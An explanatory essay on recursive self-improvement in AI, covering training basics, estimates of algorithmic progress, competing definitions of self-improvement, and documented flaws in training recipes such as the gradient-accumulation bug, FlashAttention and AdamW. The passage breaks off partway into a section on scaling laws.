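# Recursive self-improvement in AI and the automated search for flaws in architectures and training recipes

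## How AI models are built and made more efficient

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to the next round. One argument for expecting this soon is based on computer security, where AI systems have begun to find software flaws that human experts overlooked for decades. AI models are also the product of extensive software and many design choices, so the same skill might uncover waste in how developers design and train them. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of what a model consists of, how developers make one, and how they can tell that a change has improved it.

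### From design to release

The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Each is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers (the parameters) and a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that uses those numbers to turn an input into an output. The input is text split into short pieces called tokens, and the output is a probability for each possible next token. The network's *architecture* specifies which operations it performs, in what order and at what size. Most current language models use some version of the Transformer, a 2017 architecture that can process each token using information taken directly from the tokens before it. The Transformer replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier text.

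At the start of *pretraining* the parameters are random, so the output is noise. Developers then run the network over a very large body of text. At each step the network predicts the next token, a program measures how far off the prediction was (the *loss*), and a procedure called the optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens the network continues text fluently. The computing power this takes, or *compute*, is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so doubling both quadruples the compute. A large run can last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 22 researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies.

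A freshly pretrained model continues text, and developers then use *post-training* to teach it to do what users ask. Some of this is fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Another large part is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task and the training procedure makes successful attempts more likely. Chan and colleagues point out that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of feedback. A program can quickly check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, whereas checking an answer in biology may require slow and costly experiments. The *training recipe* is everything that turns an untrained network into a finished model, including the data, the optimiser, the schedules, the reinforcement learning tasks and the code that runs them.

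Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous abilities and score it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions. Most benchmarks stop being informative within years or even months because models reach the top of the scoring range. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this problem by fitting the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to a single scale of capability.

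The last component is the *scaffolding*, ordinary software outside the network. A model on its own only produces text. The scaffolding runs each command the model writes and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. A model in such a loop is an *agent*, and it can edit training code, start an experiment and read the outcome. Better scaffolding can also make an existing model more useful without retraining it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an analysis of scaffolding, prompting and fine-tuning techniques in which a single innovation often improved performance in a particular domain as much as a fivefold increase in training compute.

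### What happens between large runs

Full-scale training runs take too much compute for everyday experiments, so researchers test changes with *proxy runs*, which are small training runs used to predict how a change will behave in a large one. For example, testing a new optimiser setting at full size would take months of machine time. A researcher can instead train two small models on the same data and with the same compute, one with the current recipe and one with the new setting, and compare their losses.

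If the change helps, the researcher repeats the comparison at a few larger sizes and extends the trend to predict whether the advantage will hold, grow or fade in still larger models. Changes that pass go into the recipe for the next large run. The prediction can be wrong. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, cites one of the people who pretrained OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good only at small scale.

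A *checker* is any procedure for determining whether a proposed finding is real or a proposed change works, such as a crash detector for a software flaw, a test suite for code, or a measured training run for a new recipe. A test suite may finish in seconds, while a full training run takes months.

### Compute multipliers and effective compute

Comparisons between recipes have a natural unit. Plot performance against training compute for the old recipe, then do the same for the new one. If the new recipe reaches a given level of performance with less compute, the ratio of the old amount to the new is the *compute multiplier* of the change. *Effective compute* is physical computing power times the efficiency of the software that uses it:

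effective compute = physical compute × compute multiplier

Anthropic used both terms in a November 2026 video for prospective shareholders, which the programmer Simon Willison transcribed. In the example Willison (2026) reproduces, a model of a certain intelligence takes 100 units of compute to train. With a 4x multiplier, the company can train the same model on 25 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have taken 400.

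The company also told investors that its multipliers "stack". A 2x change and a 1.5x change do make 3x together if each saves something different, but they don't multiply if they remove the same waste. A pitch to investors is weak evidence of how often changes overlap in this way.

A multiplier also depends on the compute budget at which it is measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers and LSTMs trained with different amounts of compute. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3x at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. A researcher who had tested only at the smaller budget would have greatly underestimated the Transformer's advantage at the larger one.

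Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can also make efficiency gains look larger than they are. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. The implied multiplier of more than 30x leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation lets developers reproduce known capabilities with little compute, but it helps much less when they are trying to build something better than any existing model.

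### Where progress comes from

Forethought traces AI progress to three sources. Developers can spend more on chips, chipmakers can deliver more computing power for the same money, and researchers can improve the software, which includes architecture, training methods, data, fine-tuning and scaffolding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead lists compute, algorithms and data, which combines Forethought's two hardware sources and splits its software category in two.

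Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the later figure paid for training, research and the company's own use of its models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about 5x a year. Better chips explain only some of that growth. Gundlach and colleagues put Moore's law, a rule of thumb for progress in chips, at about 32x over a decade, or roughly 1.4x a year.

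The same safety report puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at 2x to 6x a year. Multiplying these gains by the growth in physical compute would give growth in effective compute of 10x to 30x a year. The uncertainty in that estimate comes largely from the figure for algorithmic efficiency.

### How fast software efficiency improves

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models is about 3x a year, from the 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, and it covers only pretraining. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports the paper's finding, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that developers needed half as much pretraining compute for the same performance every 8.4 months, or 2.7x less a year. The 95% confidence interval for that halving time runs from 4.5 months to 14.3. The method fits a statistical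 model to compute, performance and release date, and it assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, which is plainly untrue. In an Epoch AI essay, one of the paper's own authors concedes that correcting for this might make the true rate as much as nine times slower.

The figure of about 6x comes from Ho and colleagues and their single scale of capability. They assume that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

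*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *k* is the gain from scaling up and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). To find *k* they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within one family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, leaving out distilled ones, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

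The result depends almost entirely on *k*, which is estimated from only three model families. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives 4x a year and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20x, a difference Ho and colleagues cannot explain. Across the families, the plausible range is 1x (no progress) to 50x. When they tracked the models with the best algorithmic quality at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9x.

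Much higher estimates come from studies of *catch-up* progress, which measure how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. It then fits a line through the models at each level to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median rate across levels is 16x a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement of which levels to trust is about 60x.

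These figures include post-training, which the 3x estimate leaves out, and they cover a later period. They also count gains from anything that helps a follower, including distillation, so they are weaker evidence of how fast the leading developer's own recipe improves. The fitted lines are also unreliable. Epoch AI notes that each rests on a handful of models, and that the method has produced slopes as implausible as 30,000x a year at one level. MIRI's own forecast for the following year was lower, at 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

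All of those estimates concern training. The cost of running a finished model (*inference*) can fall at a different rate, and for some purposes it matters more, because it determines how many copies of a model a developer can run on a given set of chips. To measure this cost, Tadepalli uses the prices that providers charge for models with freely downloadable parameters. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the price of achieving a given score on GPQA Diamond fell by 3.22x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54x to 6.75x.

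*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this price-based figure with the 2024 estimate and a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and jokes about how neatly the three agree. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because one number describes pretraining compute and another describes the price of running a model, and the two need not change at the same rate. Published estimates range from 3x to 60x a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments could restrain advanced AI. Epoch AI's best guess, with post-training included, is about 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Several-fold a year seems a fair reading of the evidence, but a more exact figure depends on which quantity is being measured.

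Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that efficiency gains in pretraining came largely from two innovations rather than from many small improvements. The team retrained older designs with and without individual innovations and extrapolated the results to the compute budgets of 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for a 352x gain, and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data added 3.7x. Innovations whose benefit did not depend on scale contributed 2.6x in total over roughly a decade. The two larger gains grew with scale, which suggests that much of the yearly "software progress" came from applying those two ideas with more compute.

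The extrapolation is long, since the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and the 2023 budgets were about ten thousand times larger. The study also did not test improvements in data or post-training, and Epoch AI suspects that better data explains a large share of recent gains. If so, a search for further multipliers would find more in the training recipe than in the architecture.

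## What recursive self-improvement means

Human researchers developed the Transformer and the methods behind the other efficiency gains measured so far. The idea that machines could take over such work goes back to 1965, when Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His argument is three sentences long, and most later versions repeat or amend one of its steps.

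### Good's argument

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design "even better machines". Good thinks an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave people far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Later writers often quote the passage without that condition.

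The steps up to "even better machines" are fairly safe. If people build the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a far better designer than they are, it can probably improve on their work, unless they happened to find the best possible design. Even this is open to doubt. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes whether any system can deliberately invent a more capable one as the fundamental open problem of the field.

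The step to an explosion is much weaker. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but none is ever 22% better than the first. An explosion needs each gain in intelligence to bring a comparable gain in the ability to design the next machine. Good took this assumption for granted. The philosopher David Chalmers named it the "proportionality thesis" in 2010 (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that Good's explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some part of the process becomes a bottleneck.

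Good's argument also starts from a machine that already outperforms every person at every intellectual task. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage in which Good says it is more probable than not that someone will build such a machine within the twentieth century. The argument does not cover systems that are good at some parts of AI research and poor at others, which are the systems people argue about now.

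### A program that rewrites itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) and may have coined it, proposed that the process could start from a less intelligent system. His *seed AI* is a program that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, suggests that such a program might begin with minimal intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many iterations. Yudkowsky thought programmers would have to help it at first, because an early version would stall on its own. Later it would understand its own workings well enough to find inefficient parts and replace them.

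In his December 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky gave the example of someone asking an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This would be an ordinary programming task unless the AI stores its own memories with the old algorithm. In that case, it can install the new one in its own code and have a better memory for its next task, which may be to improve another part of itself. Yudkowsky compared the effect to reinvesting the returns on a bond in more bonds. He expected a process that improves itself in this way either to stall or to take off, and thought it very unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace.

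Today's models don't fit this description well. Nobody wrote the parameters that give a language model its abilities, and a model that read its own would find only unlabeled numbers. It can read the training code, the architecture definition and the data preparation scripts, but many changes to these take effect only when a new model is trained. Yudkowsky's program, which looks for waste in readable code, therefore resembles a search through training recipes more than a model examining itself. Better tools for interpreting neural networks could change that.

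Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a more formal version of the same idea, is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the new version is better. Yampolskiy groups it with methods that search every program up to a certain length for one that provably does better. In theory such a search finds a better program if one exists, but it needs far too much computation to be practical.

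Proof is also a poor way to check most changes to a training recipe. Nobody can prove that a new optimiser setting will lower the loss of a large model, so researchers measure the effect in proxy runs. Nivel and Thorisson, whose work Yampolskiy surveys, concluded similarly that self-programming in general has to proceed by experiment because proofs of correctness are intractable.

### What AI companies mean by it

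In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic used the term RSI for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Cunningham quotes this definition and Clark's later distinction between that "maximalist" version and a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework, as quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, describes a system that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements".

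Other companies define RSI more loosely. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some count any contribution by AI to improving models. By that standard RSI is years old, since developers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the newspaper. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a similar split over current practice, which some observers see as the early stages of Good's loop and others consider more mundane.

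Part of the disagreement is about what the AI changes. A seed AI edits its own running program, while an AI system doing research edits the code and data for another model, reading papers, writing code and running experiments much as a human researcher would. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, compares the second approach to a family line in which people ask an AI to create a better child, then ask the child to create its own. A program that rewrites itself could complete a cycle very quickly, inside the system that people want to monitor. When AI systems build a successor, each cycle may take months of training, and people can test the new model before they put it to work.

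### Assistance, automation and acceleration

Recursive self-improvement can leave more or less of the work to people. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, defines *weak recursion* as a technology being a key input into making more and better versions of itself. For example, Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. *Strong recursion* requires a technology to plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously, which as far as anyone knows has never happened.

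There is a lot of ground between the two. Cunningham quotes three milestones from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that divide it up by asking what would happen if the people, or the AI systems, disappeared from a field:

- *Adequacy*: without people, the AI systems could just barely keep producing something.
- *Parity*: losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing all the people.
- *Supremacy*: productivity would rise if the people left.

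A laboratory between parity and supremacy would still lose something by dismissing its researchers, though less than by switching off its models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow adoption could also lead companies to keep employing people even if AI becomes able to match human researchers at equal cost.

Automating all AI research would not necessarily make progress accelerate. If a laboratory replaced each researcher with an AI system that had the same ability and cost the same to run, research would continue at the same speed. If the systems worked ten times as fast, progress would jump when they arrived, but it would keep accelerating only if they improved their own research ability faster than further improvements became harder to find. Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* makes this point against predictions of a sudden takeoff. Naam accepts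 that AI is already helping to improve itself but argues that even a fully autonomous loop might be too weak to cause runaway progress.

AI progress can also accelerate without full automation. *Iron Makes Iron* reports a finding by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. The essay suggests that human researchers may specify many of those tasks, to meet objectives that managers and executives set. If so, people were still directing the work when progress on these tasks doubled in speed.

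The doubling is not by itself evidence of *self-sustaining acceleration*, which Cunningham and colleagues define as AI progress that accelerates without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. According to the essay, every leading laboratory has enormously increased the computing power it uses to run models, and these models do much of the work in question. A laboratory could keep its human staff and still meet the definition, provided that its staff and stock of chips didn't grow and each new model made further improvements come faster.

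### What "without human intervention" leaves out

The phrase "without human intervention" covers several jobs that AI could take over separately. Before a laboratory adopts a new optimiser setting, for example, someone has to choose the goal (such as cheaper training), propose the change, run the tests, decide whether the results are good enough, and allocate the compute. An AI system might propose and test every change while people keep the other three jobs.

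Setting goals is the hardest part to remove people from entirely. In TechRadar's *You would be able to say to it*, Clark imagines telling a system to make a better version of itself, which it then does completely autonomously. A person still gives the instruction, but "better" is vague, and the system would make most of the important choices in interpreting it. Zittrain suggests that people might ask each new AI to refine the current definition, in which case systems a few generations later could be quite different from earlier ones. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, published by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that no disclosed system yet sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

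Judging is easier to automate where there is a good checker. For example, a script can compare two losses and keep the recipe with the lower one. But people still decide in advance which loss to measure and how large an improvement to accept. Similarly, an AI system may be able to divide a compute budget among experiments but not increase it.

A real laboratory has more jobs than these five. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* mentions systems engineers, safety teams and people who look for new data, for example by negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. An AI that could do all the coding might still be unable to negotiate for those papers.

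### Four hard cases

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), each new system must be better than the last and also contribute more to the next round of improvement. Yampolskiy describes this as getting "better at getting better". Many kinds of self-modifying software don't meet this requirement.

An optimizing compiler translates code into a form a computer can run and makes that code faster. Its developers can also apply it to its own source code. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the first pass makes the compiler perhaps 20% more efficient, the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The compiler changes itself, and a script could repeat the process without human involvement. But the faster compiler still uses the same methods to find inefficiencies, so it soon runs out of those it can find.

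Automated hyperparameter tuning is not recursive self-improvement. Hyperparameters are settings that developers fix before training, such as how far the optimiser moves the parameters at each step. A tuning program trains models with many combinations of these settings and keeps the best. The model improves but the tuning program does not, which Yudkowsky calls non-recursive optimisation. Developers could make the process recursive by having the improved model write a better tuning program.

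An agent that edits its own prompt is closer to seed AI. It tries changes to the instructions that the model reads before each task and keeps those that raise its score on a test. The edited agent then makes the next round of edits. This process is recursive if the edits make the agent better at editing, but not if they only make it better at the tasks in the test. The model's parameters do not change, so the gains come mostly from better use of abilities it already has.

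The last case is a model that writes most of a laboratory's code, as Claude now does at Anthropic. Such a model contributes to its successor, and if the successor contributes more, the arrangement is RSI in the broad sense. The share of code a model writes is weak evidence of whether its successor will contribute more, because a model could write nearly all the code while progress depended mainly on people's choice of experiments or on the supply of chips. The arrangement is also far from meeting Favaro and Clark's definition, because people still do most of the jobs listed below.

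| Case | Who sets the goal | Who proposes changes | Who runs tests | Who or what judges results | Who allocates compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler applied to itself | People | The compiler | People or a script | Tests that people chose | People |
| Hyperparameter tuning | People | The tuning program | The tuning program | A score that people chose | People set the total and the program divides it |
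| Agent editing its prompt | People | The model | The scaffolding | A benchmark or the model | People |
| Model writing most of the code | People | People and the model | People and the model | People, with automated tests | People |
| Clark's autonomous successor | A person, in one instruction | AI | AI | AI | AI, up to what the company can supply |

### Three institutional definitions

Cunningham and colleagues think the term RSI is used too inconsistently to be useful, and replace it with four others. A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs return to it as inputs, which they think is true of most technologies. *R&D automatability* means that AI can match human researchers' improvements at equal cost. The third term, *self-sustaining acceleration*, is their main concern. They reserve *intelligence explosion* for AI capabilities becoming infinite in finite time, a much stricter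 condition than anything in Good's essay.

Sarma and colleagues keep the term and define it broadly, as AI systems contributing to their own improvement. They treat the automation of meaningful parts of AI research as having already happened and RSI as something that may follow, but the two are hard to separate. A model that writes code for its successor is automating research, and on an ordinary reading it is also contributing to the improvement of systems like itself. The broad definition suits their purpose of recommending policy across many possible futures. They want to know how much of the research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, and how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas, but they find that the laboratories don't systematically report any of these.

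The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit working on oversight of RSI, writes about the capabilities of particular systems. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* refers to AI systems "capable of self-modification and improvement". In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who leads the work, aims to separate routine AI development from "true" RSI and to identify the arrangements that need stronger safeguards. When it announced the project, IST acknowledged that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring.

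These differences affect how to classify a laboratory whose model writes most of its code. Such a laboratory has a feedback loop as Cunningham and colleagues define the term, but that alone is no evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. RAND's wording appears to cover it. IST's wording fits less well, because the model may never modify itself. A regulator who looked only for self-modifying models could miss a laboratory where hundreds of agents were improving the next model.

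The definition of self-sustaining acceleration is the most useful of the three institutions' definitions for predicting what happens next, because it directly concerns the pace of progress. However, researchers can't directly observe whether a laboratory meets it. Laboratories keep adding chips and staff, so researchers have to estimate how fast progress would have been without those additions.

### What is the "self"?

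In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tech Policy Press, November 2026), Eryk Salvaggio doubts that the "self" in the term refers to anything definite. He argues that an improvement loop needs something to generate a signal and something else to change it, and that a model cannot yet supply equally good signals for every part of its own architecture. Current AI agents are many instances of the same trained model. If they work only from one another's output, he expects their choices to converge through feedback, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker.

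His main evidence is an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished machine-learning papers and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and abandoning approaches that had failed. This supports his view that skill at tasks that can be checked automatically does not extend to all of research. The experiment is weaker evidence about a search for more efficient training recipes, where people can give the agents a clear measure of success, such as the compute needed to reach a given loss.

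One reply is that the loop as a whole improves, and no individual program has to persist through it. Yampolskiy anticipated the problem in 2015. He wrote that if each generation replaces most of its source code, it is unclear what the "self" could be, and that it may be better to think of a system that creates a different system with the same goals. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes current progress similarly, as the work of many specialised tools that researchers combine. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, which does not include a self, more efficient algorithms raise AI capabilities, and greater capabilities help researchers find still more efficient algorithms.

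Yudkowsky would have resisted this reply, at least in its widest form. In *Permitted Possibilities, & Locality*, he rejected a scenario he attributed to the economist Robin Hanson, in which many specialised AI systems, their owners and the surrounding economy take off together, although no single system could do all the work. A modern AI laboratory falls somewhere between that scenario and a single self-editing mind. It has many agents, tools and researchers, but they work within one company and on a small number of models.

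The reply is a good answer to the complaint that there is no "self", but it makes the word "recursive" less specific. If the loop can include human researchers, chipmakers and investors, then most technologies improve themselves recursively. Yampolskiy includes mixed teams of people and AI in *indirect* RSI, but he hesitates to call their present work self-improvement because the scientists remain unenhanced. The division of jobs is more informative here, because it shows which parts of the loop improve with each new model and which still depend on the same people.

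Salvaggio's worry about convergence still applies under the new wording. A thousand copies of one model may miss the same flaws, and if they also judge each other's proposals, they can approve a bad one. Testing a recipe in a training run offers some protection, because the measured loss does not depend on how the copies rated the recipe.

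## Flaws in architectures and training recipes

An automated search can improve a training recipe only if the recipe has a flaw to find. A *flaw* is any feature of an architecture or training recipe that makes it perform worse, or cost more, than a known or discoverable alternative. It may be a coding error, wasted computation, a mistaken design choice that became standard practice, or an improvement that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers have documented all four kinds, and the cases vary widely in how serious they are and in how anyone could have found them.

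### Coding errors

A serious error in ordinary software often makes a program crash or give an obviously wrong answer. An error in training code may instead produce a working model that is somewhat worse than it should be, because the optimiser still reduces the loss using whatever signal it receives.

One such error affected *gradient accumulation*. Developers update a model's parameters after processing a batch of texts, and a large batch can need more memory than their chips have. With gradient accumulation, the program splits the batch into pieces and calculates the gradient (the direction in which changing the parameters alters the loss fastest) for each piece. It then adds up the gradients and makes a single update, which should be the same as if it had processed the whole batch at once.

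In many training programs the result was different, because the code averaged the average losses of the pieces instead of averaging over all tokens. Suppose one piece contains 100 tokens with an average loss of 3, and another contains 900 tokens with an average loss of 2. The correct average over all 1,000 tokens is (300 + 1,800)/1,000 = 2.1. The faulty code got 2.5, because it counted each token in the short piece nine times as much as a token in the long one.

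A researcher noticed the discrepancy in 2021, but the error stayed in widely used code until Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a post by the makers of a fine-tuning library, describes a test of the popular theory that rounding was the cause. With the total batch fixed at 16 texts, the training loss was always higher when the batch was split into more pieces. Greater numerical precision did not help, but removing the division by the number of tokens made the loss curves match. The next day, Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) acknowledged that the problem had been in the company's own library "for some time". Correcting the loss function took a few lines of code.

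The two averages agree whenever the pieces contain equal numbers of tokens, and developers often pack pretraining text into blocks of equal length. Unsloth's claim that the error harmed everyone's training runs, including pretraining, is therefore probably too strong. Unsloth did find that the trained parameters moved further from the full-batch result as the number of pieces grew. Neither post includes a measurement of how much worse the finished models were.

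This kind of flaw suits an automated search because it is easy to check for. Anyone can run the same batch with and without accumulation and see whether the losses agree. More such errors are also likely to exist. According to *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), most training frameworks had critical problems with the technique. *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation*, a change to another training library, DeepSpeed, repairs a separate error in which the code scaled only part of the gradient.

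### Wasted computation

Code can also be correct but much slower than necessary. The number of comparisons in *attention*, the operation a Transformer uses to take information from other tokens, grows with the square of the text's length. Standard implementations wrote the full table of comparisons to the graphics chip's main memory, then read it back for the next step. Moving this data took longer than the arithmetic.

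*FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a way to process the table in blocks small enough to fit in the much faster memory on the chip, so the whole table never has to be stored. The method involves no approximation. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that it runs two to three times as fast as standard attention code in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. A full training run speeds up by less, because attention is only part of the work.

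Many researchers had already tried to make attention faster, mostly by approximating it with fewer operations. These approximations often saved little time, and *FlashAttention* says one main reason is that they ignored memory traffic. Counting floating-point operations doesn't reveal time lost to memory traffic, so a compute multiplier measured in FLOP misses FlashAttention's speedup altogether, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge.

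*FlashAttention* includes a proof that no exact attention method can need fundamentally less memory traffic than its own across all sizes of on-chip memory. The proof does not rule out other speedups, and a second version soon ran faster by dividing the work better among the chip's processors. A program can test a candidate improvement in minutes by comparing its output with the old code's and timing both.

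### Mistakes that became standard practice

Some design choices are mistaken but work well enough that few people question them. Many training recipes include *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and makes a model less likely to fit the quirks of its training data. In a version from 1988, the update is

θ ← (1 − λ)θ − α*g*

where θ is a parameter, *g* its gradient, α the step size and λ the fraction by which the parameter shrinks. A related method, L2 regularisation, adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss, which changes the gradient from *g* to *g* + λ′θ. Under stochastic gradient descent, the simplest common optimiser, the update is then θ − α(*g* + λ′θ). This is identical to weight decay if λ′ = λ/α, so popular software libraries implemented the penalty and called it weight decay.

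L2 regularisation and weight decay are not equivalent under Adam, a widely used optimiser from 2014. Adam divides each parameter's update, including the part from the L2 penalty, by the typical size of the parameter's recent gradients. The penalty therefore shrinks a parameter only about a tenth as much if its gradients are ten times larger. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) moved the decay outside the division and called the result AdamW. AdamW reduced test error on image classification by a relative 15%.

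Researchers already knew that models trained with Adam often did worse on new data than models trained with plain gradient descent. They had looked for the cause in the shape of the loss function and in problems inherent to optimisers like Adam. Loshchilov and Hutter found that a major factor was that libraries used L2 regularisation in place of weight decay.

The correction took time to spread. DeepMind still used Adam for Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter language model of 2021. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) compared the two optimisers. AdamW finished clearly ahead, but it overtook Adam only about 80% of the way through training, so a proxy run that stopped halfway would have favoured Adam.

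Researchers adopted AdamW without fully knowing why it works. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) says the reason for its advantage is not well understood and proposes that AdamW keeps different parts of a network learning at similar rates. AdamW may also be flawed. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) discusses a variant that reduces the decay along with the step size in certain layers, which keeps the parameters and gradients steadier during training.

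Reinforcement learning offers a more recent example. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. The model answers each question several times, and the training program scores answer *i* relative to the group:

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − μ)/σ

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The program then divides the score by the answer's length. As *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains, this gives short correct answers a larger reward per token and long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of an equally wrong answer of 100 tokens, so training does less to discourage long mistakes.

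R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that some of this growth may come from the length bias rather than from the model learning to reason at greater length. The paper also identifies a bias from dividing by σ. When a model's attempts at a question nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, σ is small, so the question gets extra weight.

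The same paper found the length bias in every open-source implementation it examined of PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. PPO's formula does not include that division, so a careful comparison of the code with the formula would have exposed the error. GRPO's formula does include it, so code that follows the formula faithfully has the same flaw, and finding it required asking whether the formula rewards the right thing.

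The practical effect of the bias is less clear. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that an experiment showed the same performance trends when repeated with a corrected version of GRPO. The experiment was about the roles of correct and incorrect answers in training, so it does not measure how much the correction helps, but it gives no sign of a large effect.

### The scaling-law error

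The most expensive well-documented mistake concerned how large to make a model. Training compute *C* depends on the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more operations per parameter. With a fixed compute budget, a developer who doubles the size of the model therefore has to halve the amount of training text.

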